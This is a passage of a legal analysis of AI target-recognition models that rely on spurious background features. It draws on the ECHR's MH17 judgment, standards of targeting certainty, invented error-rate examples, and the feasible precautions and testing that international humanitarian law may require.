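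In paragraph 459, the judges accepted the Dutch description of the launcher's radar because Russia had never contested it. They held that deploying a Buk-TELAR without the rest of its system, and without "other measures capable of accurately identifying military targets", would violate the principle of distinction. The duty to take precautions would also require further steps to identify the target.

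The judges tied the breach to the missing safeguards, so they did not need to ban the launcher itself. Their reasoning leaves room for a lawful launch from the same vehicle if the crew has reliable information from elsewhere. The Dutch government had argued more broadly that a Buk-TELAR on its own cannot distinguish civilian from military targets, and that states may never use such weapons.

### The inference from silence

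Only Russia could say whether anyone had made such checks, because the missile's crew, its orders and any steps to verify the target were within Russia's "exclusive knowledge" (paragraph 454). Russia gave no operational information when it contested the Court's jurisdiction, and it took no part in the later stage on the merits. It had also refused requests from the international investigation team and the Dutch examining magistrate to identify the crew and to interview the commander of the brigade that owned the launcher, saying that the evidence of Russian involvement was insufficient. The judges found this implausible given how much evidence the investigators had collected.

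In paragraph 460, the European Court inferred from the evidence and from Russia's silence that nobody had taken any other measure to verify the target. The Hague court also lacked this information, and it did not establish what the crew had done. It was trying individuals and could decide whether each defendant was guilty without knowing this. The European Court was ruling on a state that had the information and withheld it.

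Sommardal (ECHR Blog, 2025) observes that the inference allowed the Court to avoid the more debatable question of how to assess a mistake of fact. The reasoning still gives states a motive to keep records. If a government cannot or will not show how it identified a target, a court may reject its claim of reasonable mistake without assessing it. For a strike that relied on a model, the state's defence could depend on the same records that an investigator would need to find out whether the model used a shortcut.

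The inference has limits as a precedent because Russia had refused almost all cooperation and there was strong independent evidence of where the missile came from. The judges would face a harder choice if a state took part in the case, disclosed some of its records and kept others secret on security grounds.

### Why the attack was indiscriminate

The judges concluded from these findings, in paragraph 461, that the launch breached the principles of distinction and precautions and was an indiscriminate attack. Because it could not be a lawful act of war, they found no conflict between the law of war and Article 2, and held that Russia had violated the right to life.

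The Court found the attack indiscriminate in a single sentence, citing Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, which protects civilian objects, although Article 51 defines indiscriminate attacks. It did not explain which part of that definition applied. The missile destroyed the aircraft the crew fired at, so the most likely explanation is that a crew with no means of telling military from civilian aircraft cannot direct an attack at a military objective in any meaningful sense, however accurate its missile.

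### The duty to reduce the risk beforehand

The court found a second violation, based on what Russia did before anyone fired. Article 2 also requires a state to protect life when its authorities know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk. The court held in paragraph 464 that Russia met this condition because it deployed the launcher where civilian flights were still operating and the launcher could not distinguish airliners from military aircraft.

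The Dutch government had listed steps that Russia could have taken:

- closing its own airspace near the border, which would have diverted flights bound for Russia
- bringing in air traffic controllers, who knew where civil aircraft were and could have told the crew
- telling Ukraine that the launcher was there
- issuing a formal warning to airlines

The Court described these as the "very minimum steps" for a state deploying such a destructive weapon (paragraph 465). Russia took none of them and never argued that they would have been too burdensome. The judges called this "a cavalier attitude" to civilian lives.

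The controllers would have given the crew a second source of identification, and the other measures would have moved civilians out of danger, but none of these steps would have improved the radar. People other than the crew were responsible for all of them. The judges also thought it unnecessary to decide whether a Russian soldier or a separatist had fired, since Russia was responsible for both. The same reasoning suits an autonomous weapon, whose users choose its area and targets before launch.

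### Where the comparison with a model holds

A target-recognition model that labels vehicles by their surroundings resembles the launcher in that both classify targets by something other than the legal distinction between civilian and military. The first difference between them is that the model's label usually gives some information about civilian status, while the launcher's gave none.

Suppose, to take invented figures, that on familiar ground a model labels 90% of tanks and 5% of farm trucks as "tank", a ratio of 18. If half the vehicles in the area are tanks and half are farm trucks, a vehicle with that label is a tank about 95% of the time. On new ground with the same mix of vehicles, the model might give the label to 60% of tanks and 40% of trucks. The ratio would fall to 1.5, close to the launcher's ratio of 1, and the label would be right only 60% of the time. The software would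 look the same to its operator in both places.

In paragraph 459, the Court required measures capable of "accurately" identifying military targets. It did not need to say how accurate they must be, because the launcher could not do this at all. The judgment therefore condemns relying on a label with no value, and by extension on one with almost none, but it sets no threshold for models whose labels fall in between.

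The launcher's defect was also built in and, according to the Netherlands, a known risk. Any trained crew could treat "foe" as meaning only "not ours" and use other information to identify the aircraft. A model's shortcut, however, can go unnoticed even by its developer. The duty to prevent the risk depends on what the authorities knew or ought to have known, so a state could argue that nobody had discovered the shortcut. The finding on distinction in paragraph 459 contains no such condition. Whether ignorance of a model's flaw excuses the commander who relied on it is a separate question.

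A government defending a strike would also dispute the technical evidence. Its own experts could point out that the masking experiments on radar images gave no agreed figure for how much a network relies on the background. In the launcher case, the judges adopted one side's description of the radar because nobody disputed it, and a radar with two possible labels is simple to describe.

Read literally, paragraph 459 also covers attacks that happen to hit a military target, because it ties the breach of distinction to using the launcher without other means of identification, whatever the missile strikes. If the crew had fired on the same label and destroyed a Ukrainian transport plane, it would have had no better grounds for firing. This reading is an inference from the wording, since the judges were ruling on a destroyed airliner. It is still the strongest support in the judgment for the view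 that an attacker can hit a real military target and breach the law because it had no good reason to think the target was military.

### How far the ruling reaches

The Court ruled on Russia's responsibility as a state. Its *Q&A* (2025) on the judgment stresses that the Court is not a criminal tribunal and cannot examine whether anyone committed war crimes. A prosecutor could use the Court's account of what verification requires, but would still have to prove a defendant's state of mind.

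Commentators have mostly welcomed the Court's readiness to apply the law of targeting. In 2021, it had declined to judge the active fighting in the 2008 war between Georgia and Russia. Nakashidze (2025), in *Not Afraid of International Humanitarian Law Anymore*, calls the MH17 analysis unreservedly clear but notes that the Court has yet to decide what happens when an attack complies with the law of war but violates Article 2. A strike that used a well-tested model and killed civilians through a reasonable mistake could raise that question. Nakashidze also thinks it is unclear whether the Court will take the same approach in later cases.

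On 7 October 2025, a smaller panel of the European Court of Human Rights decided *Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025), a case about a photojournalist's death in what appears to have been a missile strike during the 2008 war. It held that Russia had no jurisdiction under the European Convention on Human Rights during the five days of active hostilities, so the judges could not examine the strike. In the MH17 case, by contrast, Russia had controlled the launch site. An army that strikes a country where it controls no territory may therefore escape the Court's review, although the Grand Chamber did accept jurisdiction over Russia's planned attacks across Ukraine. The United States and Israel are not parties to the Convention, so the Court cannot hear complaints against them.

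No later judgment appears to have applied paragraphs 458 to 461 to another mistaken attack. When the Grand Chamber ruled, more than 500 relatives of the MH17 victims had applications pending, and compensation for the Netherlands was undecided. In *Storimans-Verhulst*, which became final in January 2026, the judges found that Russia had failed to investigate the photojournalist's death effectively, despite the lack of jurisdiction over the strike.

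## Can a commander reasonably rely on a model that uses the wrong feature?

A model that relies on a spurious feature usually gives its operator some information about the target, unlike the launcher that brought down MH17. Whether a commander may act on the model's label depends on how sure an attacker must be that the target is military, and on whether the label gives the commander good reason to be that sure.

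### How sure an attacker must be

Additional Protocol I sets out what attackers must presume "in case of doubt", but not how much doubt triggers the presumption. If any doubt were enough, almost no attack would be lawful. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) rejects that reading because states have always attacked some targets despite doubt. The diplomats who drafted the Protocol in the 1970s debated more precise wordings. Belgium and the United Kingdom, for example, proposed ending the presumption once an attacker had reasonable grounds to suppose that a person was about to commit a hostile act. The conference rejected such amendments and left the amount of doubt unspecified.

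Lawyers agree that speculation is never enough, but their formulas for how much certainty is enough differ. Under the British military manual, a person gets the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt", and this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. American soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq needed "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. In 2013 the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, but as a matter of policy, which can be stricter than the law.

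Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, borrows a scale from US law on police searches, which requires more evidence for more intrusive searches. An attacker would need only reasonable suspicion to strike soldiers or military equipment, and probable cause to strike objects that normally serve civilians. To strike a civilian who may be taking part in the fighting, the attacker would need evidence that participation was more likely than not. The scale is hard to apply to a model's label because striking a tank requires less evidence than striking a farm truck, so the attacker would have to know what the vehicle is before knowing how much evidence to demand.

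Adil Haque sets a higher minimum standard. The evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and it must be reliable enough to justify forming a belief. The required certainty rises above this minimum as the danger of wrongly sparing the target falls.

Schmitt and Schauss prefer a sliding scale, which they write as a formula:

V_DE × P_DE > V_UH × P_UH

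V_DE is the value of the effect the attacker wants, and P_DE is the probability of achieving it. V_UH is the harm to civilians or their property if the identification is wrong, and P_UH is the probability of that harm. Suppose the weapon always destroys what it hits and destroying a tank always helps the attacker. The attack is then lawful if the value of destroying a tank times the chance that the vehicle is a tank exceeds the harm of destroying a civilian vehicle times the chance that the vehicle is civilian.

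Schmitt and Schauss use the formula to show that an attacker may accept more doubt about a more valuable target. They do not want commanders to put numbers into it, and they decline to name a threshold. Under their formula, but not under Haque's approach, an attacker whose evidence is better than speculation could strike a vehicle that is probably civilian if it might be a valuable enough target.

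It takes much less doubt to require an attacker to look again than to forbid the attack. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, cites the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, under which planners must call for more information if they have even slight doubt, and the information must get a "serious check of its accuracy". Voss, a US Air Force Reserve intelligence officer, adds that commanders should ask whether another explanation would fit the same evidence. An officer who is sure enough to fire may therefore still have to check again if there is time.

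### The American manual since 2023

The US Law of War Manual accepted a presumption of civilian status in July 2023. It had previously argued that such a presumption would demand a degree of certainty at odds with "the realities of war", in a passage quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*. The revision also added section 5.5.3, on feasible precautions to verify targets, according to the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). It sets no percentage for the certainty required. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, Voss (2023) called the change in legal interpretation significant but thought it created confusion about how to carry it out.

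The 2023 text still appears to be in force in December 2026, but the Pentagon has cut back the people who would help commanders apply it. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in March that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had removed senior military lawyers and abolished the teams that advised on civilians in the area of operations. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported in August that the military might partly restore its wider civilian-harm programme. Modirzadeh (2025) describes a movement among lawyers preparing for large-scale war to interpret the rules in ways that place fewer limits on commanders. A rule based on what a reasonable commander would do can loosen in this way without anyone amending the manual.

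### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

Suppose one in 50 vehicles in a district is military. In the scenes where the army tested its model, the model flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. In a new scene, it flags 60% of military vehicles and 10% of civilian ones. These figures are invented, but researchers did find that radar models performed worse when moved to new ground. The table applies the figures to 5,000 vehicles, 100 of them military.

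| Invented figures | Test scenes | New scene |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged, out of 100 | 95 | 60 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged, out of 4,900 | 49 | 490 |
| Chance that a flagged vehicle is military | 66% | 11% |
| Share of all vehicles labelled correctly | 98.9% | 89.4% |

Even in the test scenes, a third of the flagged vehicles are civilian. The model rarely flags a civilian vehicle, but civilian vehicles outnumber military ones 49 to 1, so even a low error rate produces many false flags. If half the vehicles were military, the same error rates would make about 99% of the flags correct. An army that tests the model on equal numbers of tanks and trucks will therefore overestimate the share of flags that would be correct in an ordinary district, whether or not the model uses a shortcut.

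In the new scene, the model wrongly flags ten times as many civilian vehicles. Overall accuracy falls by less than ten points, but the chance that a flagged vehicle is military falls from 66% to 11%. Overall accuracy is misleading here because 98% of the vehicles are civilian, so a model that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

If the probability that the vehicle is military is 11%, an attacker who knew the figure would have "substantial doubt" on any ordinary meaning of the words, and the evidence would fail Haque's test. On the sliding scale, destroying a tank would have to be worth more than eight times the harm of destroying a civilian vehicle and its occupants. At 66%, lawyers would disagree. The vehicle is more likely than not to be military, but few people would say an attacker has "reasonable certainty" when there is a one-in-three chance of killing a farmer, and an attacker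 with time to look again would have to do so.

The commander sees none of these percentages. Intelligence staff may have a fair idea of how many tanks are in the district, but only a test there would reveal the new error rates. Even without a test, the number of vehicles flagged is a warning sign. The model flags 144 vehicles out of 5,000 in the test scenes and 550 in the new scene. A headquarters that expects about 100 tanks has reason to distrust a list of 550, and a reasonable commander would ask why it is so long.

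### Why the confidence score may stay high

The commander sees a score beside each label, but the model calculates that score from the image alone, without accounting for how rare tanks are in the district or whether the army ever tested the model there.

Many classifiers add up the evidence for a label and convert the total into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−total). A hypothetical model that learned from tanks at the edge of a wood and trucks at an open depot might start from a total of −1, add 3.5 if there are trees and add 1 if there is a turret.

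| Invented example | Total | Score for "tank" |
|---|---|---|
| Tank beside trees (as in training) | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Truck in the open (as in training) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Truck beside trees | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Tank in the open | 0 | 0.50 |

If the software lists everything that scores above 0.90, the model sorts the training scenes perfectly. In a district where farmers park in the shade, it lists their trucks at 0.92 and misses the tanks in the open. A truck scores high because it is in the shade, which is the cue the model learned, and its score on the screen looks much like a real tank's.

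A sounder model can also mislead if military vehicles are rarer where it is used than in the images used to test it. Suppose half the test images showed military vehicles, and engineers found that 93% of the vehicles scored 0.93 were military. Where only one vehicle in 50 is military, about 21% of the vehicles with that score would be military, even if every vehicle looked exactly as it did in the test. This is because the odds of 93 to 7 have to be divided by 49, the number of civilian vehicles for each military one.

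Confidence scores sometimes fall on unfamiliar images, so a drop is worth heeding. But a steady score offers little reassurance, since the program in the Air Force's 2021 experiment was "confidently wrong."

### The analyst who agrees with the model

Armies usually answer these worries by pointing to the person who reviews the label. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, thinks this reassurance has led people to underestimate decision-support systems, because they assume a human will catch the errors. Dorsey's standard is what a reasonable military commander, trained and competent, would decide in similar conditions with the information available.

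Dorsey describes several ways software can weaken that judgment. People may rely too heavily on its recommendations (automation bias) or anchor on the first figure they see, which pulls their later estimates towards it. Commanders who keep following recommendations may also lose the skill of deciding without them. Long target lists make all of this worse, since staff who are short of time may skip verification. The policy note deals mainly with estimates of civilian harm, but a label of "tank, 0.92" can anchor an analyst in the same way as a casualty estimate.

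The value of the review depends on how independent the analyst's errors are of the model's. Suppose an analyst reviews the 550 flagged vehicles in the new scene and approves 95% of the 60 that are military. An analyst who has a clear image and judges it without relying on the model's label might approve 5% of the 490 civilian vehicles. About 82 vehicles would go forward, and 70% of them would be military. If the analyst accepts the label for half of the civilian vehicles, about 300 would go forward and only 19% would be military. These figures are also invented. The procedure on paper is the same in both cases, with a trained person approving every target.

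To see this difference, a court would have to ask not only whether a human approved the target, but also what the analyst could see, how long the analyst had to decide, and how often analysts in that unit rejected the model's labels. If they almost never rejected labels on terrain where the model was often wrong, their approval did little to catch its errors.

Under Dorsey's standard, if every competent commander in an army relies on the same software, relying on it would be reasonable merely because it is common. The Galić trial judges used a better test, asking whether the attacker made "reasonable use of the information available". Under that test, a common practice can still be unreasonable, especially once the software's flaws are known.

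### People use proxies too

Nobody can see military status directly. The Galić judges listed clothing, activity, age and sex as signs of it, and an older US naval handbook told combatants to judge by a person's "behavior, location and attire". None of these signs makes a person a fighter, so a defender of the model can fairly ask why a treeline should be a worse sign than a jacket.

A commander who relies on such a model can point out that Article 57 requires attackers to verify the target, not to explain how they recognised it. Commanders act on reports from informants whose methods they do not know and on radars whose workings they could not describe, and they rightly care how often those sources have been accurate. An experienced sergeant may sense that a truck is out of place without being able to say why. Location is also part of the legal definition of a military objective, so a target's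 surroundings can be relevant. If tank crews in a given war tend to hide at the edges of woods, a vehicle's position at the edge of a wood is evidence that it is a tank. The signs people use to identify targets fail badly at times too, as they did in the Kabul drone strike.

Critics respond that a spurious feature lacks the connection to its target that a uniform or a radar signal has. Article 44(3) of the Protocol obliges combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians when they attack or prepare to attack, so a uniform marks a fighter because the law and the army both intend it to. A missile that homes in on a radar's emissions follows a signal that the radar produces by doing its military work. The trees, by contrast, appeared with the tanks because somebody chose to photograph the tanks there.

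The critics also point out that a soldier who judges by clothing knows it. On learning that local farmers wear surplus army jackets, the soldier can immediately give jackets less weight, though people are not always good at revising their judgments. But an officer who doesn't know that the model responds to trees has no reason to worry when farmers start parking under them.

Both sides are partly right, because the answer depends on the conditions in which the army tested the model. If it recently tested the model on the same ground, in the same season and with the same mix of vehicles, it has a direct measurement of how often the label is right. While those conditions hold, it matters much less whether the model relies on turrets or trees. If the army tested the model somewhere else, it has to argue that the result carries over, which requires some idea of what the result depended on. A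 model that relied on trees will not keep its accuracy in open country, though one that relied on turrets should.

The law need not require an explanation for its own sake. A commander can reasonably rely on a proxy if there is good evidence that it works where the model is being used and some way to notice when it stops working. A commander who has only a score from another place lacks both, even if the score is high.

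### Weapons that strike without an analyst

Nobody looks at the vehicle before an autonomous weapon hits it, so the commander's grounds at launch must be sufficient by themselves. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood replies to critics of such weapons by arguing that distinction applies to attacks, not weapons.

Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians usually inside, where up to 20 civilian deaths are supposed to be proportionate. A precision bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would identify the soldiers by their uniforms, but it would also shoot three to five civilians, because its software misclassifies mops and brooms as rifles and telephone receivers as pistols. Critics object that the drone targets those civilians, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally. Wood answers that the drone is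 not an agent and only carries out a process. The attacker would direct either weapon at the command centre, a lawful target, and the drone would kill fewer civilians.

The argument is strong for the command centre largely because people had already identified it as military without the drone's help and the commander knew which mistakes the drone makes. A commander who uses a weapon to search a district for tanks may have neither advantage. If the weapon strikes a farm truck, the truck was not near a military objective that the commander had chosen, and only the model's label made the truck look like one.

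In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former US State Department lawyer, describes a case closer to the problem. A hypothetical loitering weapon recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but also mistakes one in ten school buses for an armoured vehicle. In an area with ten school buses for every armoured vehicle, about half of its strikes would hit buses. Trumbull proposes limiting when and where the weapon is used. An operator could launch it at night, when the buses are empty, and program it to stay at least 500 feet away from schools, where buses usually park.

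Launching at night, when buses are empty, reduces deaths but not misidentification, because an empty bus is still a civilian object. Keeping the weapon away from schools does reduce misidentification. Both measures depend on knowing that the model misidentifies buses. An operator who knew that the model responded to woodland could keep the weapon out of woodland, but an operator who had only the 99% figure would not know which places to avoid. Discovering the shortcut therefore exposes a commander to blame, but it also makes a lawful use of the weapon possible.

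### Six cases

Suppose an attacker relied on the model's label, the label was reliable enough to act on according to the figures available to the attacker, and no other feasible check settled what the vehicle was. The legal result then depends on what the vehicle was and on whether anyone knew, or could have learned, about the shortcut. In the table, "known" means that the person who decided on the attack knew of the shortcut and did nothing to offset it.

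| Shortcut | Vehicle | Distinction | Precautions | Criminal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscoverable | Civilian | Disputed | No breach | None |
| Undiscoverable | Military | No breach | No breach | None |
| Discoverable by feasible testing | Civilian | Breach | Breach | None for carelessness |
| Discoverable by feasible testing | Military | Disputed | Breach, on the better view | None |
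| Known | Civilian | Breach | Breach | Possible if reckless |
| Known | Military | Disputed | Breach | Very unlikely |

**Undiscoverable shortcuts.** When the vehicle was civilian, the long-standing dispute is whether a careful mistake can breach the law, a question the European Court left open in the MH17 case. The Minab strike has revived it. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, wrote that the strike appeared to breach the bans on making civilians and civilian objects the object of attack. Under the narrower view in a Just Security reply to the experts' letter on Minab, a mistake breaches the law only if it was unreasonable in the circumstances.

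Few states should be able to claim that they could not have known their model relied on a spurious feature. Researchers have warned since 2004 that radar models can learn the background, so a state that fields one knows the general danger even if it has not found the particular feature. It would have to show that it looked for spurious features by every practicable means and found none. It also loses this excuse once a review of past strikes could reveal the feature.

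If feasible testing would have revealed the model's shortcut and the vehicle was civilian, both sides of the debate about mistakes reach the same result, because a mistake that a feasible test would have prevented is not reasonable. They may still disagree about who broke the rule. Article 57(2) applies to those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and an engineer who skipped a test two years earlier did neither. A state could argue that its officer received a certified system with a good report and did everything feasible from a command post.

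The better view is that a state cannot separate its officers' conduct from that of its laboratories. What is feasible for an army includes what its laboratories can do before a war, and Article 57(1) separately requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. The state may therefore be responsible even if the officer is blameless. Trumbull (2026) makes a similar argument about Minab in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, warning that the search for guilty individuals should not obscure the state's responsibility. Carelessness is not enough for the crime in Galić, so a prosecutor would have to look to lesser offences such as dereliction of duty.

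An officer who knows that the model flags trucks because they are under trees, and strikes them on the basis of its flags alone, is reckless under Galić but probably lacks the knowledge that the Rome Statute requires. An officer who knows that a shortcut raises the error rate from one flag in 200 to one in 100 is less likely to be reckless than one who knows that nine flags in ten are wrong. No court has said where between those error rates recklessness begins.

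Knowledge is also hard to prove. The engineers may know about the shortcut while the officer knows only that the system "has limitations". Such a vague warning would seldom show that the officer accepted a specific risk, so an army that keeps its test reports general may protect its officers from prosecution. General reports would not protect the state, because it ought to know what its engineers found.

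### When the target really is a tank

If the vehicle under the trees is a tank, there is a serious argument that nothing went wrong. Article 52(2) defines a military objective by what the object is and does, and does not mention what the attacker believed. Article 48 requires attackers to direct their operations only against military objectives, and this attacker did. Courts judge attackers on the information they had at the time, but that rule developed to protect people who made honest errors, and it would be odd to use it against someone who made none. Nobody unlawfully lost property or a relative, so nobody has a claim. The Galić definition of the crime of attacking civilians requires death or serious injury among civilians, and there was neither here.

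On the other side, several rules concern what the attacker does before the weapon hits anything, including the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. An attacker who skips a feasible check has failed in that duty, even if a tank happens to be under the trees that morning. Article 48 also requires the parties to "distinguish" between military and civilian objects, and a person who hits a tank by luck has not done so. A commander who in effect fires at whatever stands beside trees also comes close to carrying out an indiscriminate attack as Article 51 defines it. Paragraph 459 of the MH17 judgment supports this side too.

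The case that the attacker breached the duty to take precautions is much stronger than the case against. One could argue that the duty to verify exists only to spare civilians, so skipping a check harms no interest the law protects when no civilian was there. But the attacker did not know whether civilians were there, and the duty exists for people in that position.

Distinction is more difficult, as the invented district shows. Suppose a commander strikes all 550 flagged vehicles in the new scene, giving the same order with the same knowledge each time, and destroys 60 military vehicles and 490 civilian ones. If distinction depends on what each vehicle was, the commander complied with it 60 times and breached it 490 times. That is a coherent way to work out afterwards what a state owes and to whom, but it is useless as guidance because the commander could not have known before any given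 strike whether it would be lawful.

How informative the label was should therefore matter. If it gave almost no information about whether a vehicle was military, each strike was indiscriminate, including the 60 that hit military vehicles. If the label was informative but the army skipped a test that would have shown its limits, the better view is that a strike on a real tank breached only the duty to verify. The line between these situations is vague, and lawyers who think the principle of distinction protects only actual civilians will reject that line altogether.

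Autonomous weapons make it harder to hold the objective view, on which an attack's lawfulness depends on what the target actually is. The commander decides to attack at launch, before the weapon has selected a vehicle, so no particular object's true nature could make that decision lawful. A lawyer advising on the launch can assess only how likely the weapon is to strike civilian vehicles where and when it will operate. If that likelihood is too high, the launch is unlawful from the start, even if the weapon later attacks a tank.

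A state that is breaking a rule must stop, even if the breach has harmed no one and the state owes no compensation. If an army studies a successful strike and finds that its model responded to the trees rather than the tank, it cannot count the destroyed tank as evidence that the model works, and it must change how it uses the model before the next launch.

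## What checks on a model do feasible precautions require?

An officer who sees the label "tank" on a screen may have time for only one more look. By then, a contractor has chosen the training pictures, a laboratory has tested the model, and a headquarters has decided to use it in the officer's district. Those earlier steps largely determine whether the label is right, and they offer the best chances to find a spurious feature. If the duty to verify begins only when the label appears, those chances have already passed.

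### Does the duty cover the model itself?

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I refers to verifying the objectives to be attacked and does not mention the instruments used to find them. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) argues from the rule's purpose that it covers those instruments too. If a staff carefully establishes that a factory is military, but then orders pilots to bomb from too high to tell it from civilian factories nearby, the careful work protects nobody unless the law also covers the careless order.

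Wolf also cites the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY prosecutor. The committee wrote that commanders must make their forces "use available technical means to properly identify targets". Wolf concludes that attackers must make every feasible check at each stage where doing so can lower the chance of hitting a civilian by mistake.

In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), Natali Gbele argues that the duty to take feasible precautions includes making sure that the AI system is accurate and reliable. On this view, having a human make the decision does not satisfy the duty if poorly validated software filtered what that person saw. Gbele bases this on the duty to verify and on the separate duty in Article 57(2)(a)(ii) to take care in choosing the means and methods of attack. The duty to verify is the firmer basis here, because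 the other clause is about keeping incidental harm low, and harm to a farm truck that a crew deliberately aims at is not incidental.

### Who owes which check?

Article 57 binds the parties to the conflict and the people who plan or decide on attacks. A software company is usually neither, so its obligations depend mostly on its contract. A state that wants to know whether a model relies on scenery therefore has to buy the model under a contract that also covers the information needed to check this, including the test results and a description of the training pictures.

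A headquarters knows the region, the season and roughly how much civilian traffic there is, while the officer who approves the strike knows what one image shows. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". That is partly right, because software can't owe a legal duty, but the operator is the person least able to discover that a model relies on a shortcut. The sensible reading is that each check falls to whoever can still make it in time, and the state is responsible for all of them.

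### Why one weapons review is not enough

Each state conducts its own Article 36 review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, and states seldom publish the results. The article does not list tests or set a date for a second review.

A single review works tolerably well for a rifle, which fires the same way in the next country. A model, however, changes when a contractor retrains it. Adding ten thousand pictures of tanks in snow may fix one weakness but teach the model a new cue that happened to appear in those pictures. Moving a model to a new area leaves its software unchanged, so a rule that requires a new review after a modification would not apply, yet the share of civilian vehicles that the model flags may rise tenfold. Conditions also change while the model stays in one place. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can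 fail six months into operational use.

Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, doubts that Article 36 reviews are enough for AI decision-support systems, but wants these systems to undergo them as rigorously as weapons do. Whether Article 36 covers them is disputed, because a program that only recommends targets may not be a "means or method of warfare".

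Article 36 requires a state to determine whether using a weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", so a reviewer can limit a model's approval to the sensor, terrain, season and viewing angles used in testing. Use in other conditions would then count as unreviewed. No treaty body has adopted this reading, but a state that already has the test results would need to do little more to follow it.

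### Wolf's stages

Wolf divides targeting with a decision-support system into legal qualification, classification, and identification and location. An attacker can make a different mistake at each.

Legal qualification means deciding which people or things are lawful targets, such as "all tanks of the opposing army". Wolf finds little sign that states use AI for this, so the traditional precautions apply.

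Classifying a vehicle means deciding whether it belongs to that class. The first choice is whether to use software. If analysts make fewer false identifications without it, working without it is a possible precaution, even though it is slower. The next choice is which features to use. Some features, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, are the reason the law allows the attack. Others, such as a uniform, are proxies that only tend to accompany that reason. Wolf's precautions are to measure how often a set of proxies picks out civilians, to look for better proxies, and to consider both false identifications and missed targets when setting the threshold for a match.

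In Wolf's example, 99% of people who match every proxy are lawful targets, but half of all lawful targets don't match every proxy. Lowering the threshold to a 90% match would find more of those targets but also misidentify more civilians as targets.

The word "choice" is misleading for a model that reads images, because the model learns its features in training and nobody chooses them. Wolf comes close to this problem in a passage on bias, where a model trained on fighters from one ethnic group and civilians from another learns to treat ethnicity as a sign of being a fighter, and is then used in a place where the civilians belong to the first group. An engineer can't weigh that proxy against alternatives until a test reveals it, so the precaution has to start with finding out which features the model learned.

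A person then confirms or rejects the proposal. Wolf distinguishes a plausibility test, in which the analyst asks "Does this look right?", from a check of a feature that the software did not use. For example, according to a disputed 2024 report in +972 Magazine, a system called Lavender rated residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The only human check the report described was whether the person was male. That check used a separate feature, but it could not reject any civilian men.

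Identification and location matter when time passes between the label and the strike. If a model labels a vehicle at noon and a missile arrives at one o'clock, somebody has to establish that the vehicle at those coordinates is still the one the model labeled.

### When a check counts as feasible

Wolf treats a check as feasible when the civilian harm it prevents outweighs its military disadvantages, which may be delay, the need for extra staff, danger to the attacker's own troops or the escape of targets. If two strikes in ten wrongly hit civilian vehicles, a check that halves the errors spares ten vehicles in every hundred strikes. If one strike in a hundred is wrong, the same check spares one vehicle in every two hundred strikes. An army with the higher error rate may therefore have to accept a delay that an army with the lower rate can refuse.

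Wolf's reading is generous to attackers because a check that is possible may no longer be required if it is expensive. The usual definition of "feasible" supports this reading, since it includes military considerations. But Wolf adds in a footnote that an attack without the check must still meet the minimum standard of distinction and the rule on excessive harm. An army that cannot check a nearly worthless label therefore may not attack based on that label.

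Weighing the burden of a check against its benefit also requires knowing the model's error rate. An army that never measured how often its model flags civilian vehicles as targets cannot show that the burden of a check outweighed its benefit.

### Six checks and what they cost

A planned strike here means one prepared over hours or days. A fleeting strike is one on a target available only briefly, such as a rocket launcher that will be gone in ten minutes.

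| Check | Who can make it | Planned strike | Fleeting strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background-only control | Developer or state laboratory | Feasible, before fielding | Feasible, before fielding |
| Test on local images | Headquarters with technicians | Feasible with a few days' notice | Only if done on arrival |
| Second kind of sensor | Headquarters or crew | Usually feasible | If both sensors are already there |
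| Human look at the raw image | Analyst | Feasible | Seconds, and only with a data link |
| Limits on place and season | Headquarters | Feasible | Feasible, set in advance |
| Stored records | Whoever runs the software | Feasible | Feasible if automatic |

A background-only control requires computing time and the labour of marking where the vehicle is in each test image. It detects reliance on ground and trees, but not on cues from the vehicle itself or from the camera, such as the viewing angle. It also doesn't measure how often the model mistakes civilian vehicles for targets, which is the error rate that matters most under the law. A laboratory should therefore also place civilian trucks in the scenery where the tanks stood and count how many the model flags. There is no accepted pass mark, but combat conditions are unlikely to excuse skipping tests that engineers can finish before the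 model leaves the laboratory.

The error that kills civilians can be measured on ordinary traffic in the area of operations, so testing for it does not require pictures of enemy tanks there. In the invented district, one vehicle in 50 is military and the model finds 95% of the military ones. For 95% of its flags to be right, it may wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 1,000. When a test of *n* cases produces no errors, the true error rate is, with 95% confidence, below roughly 3/*n*. A test on about 3,000 different civilian vehicles without a false flag would therefore be enough. Analysts would need to examine only the vehicles that the model flags, rather than label all 3,000.

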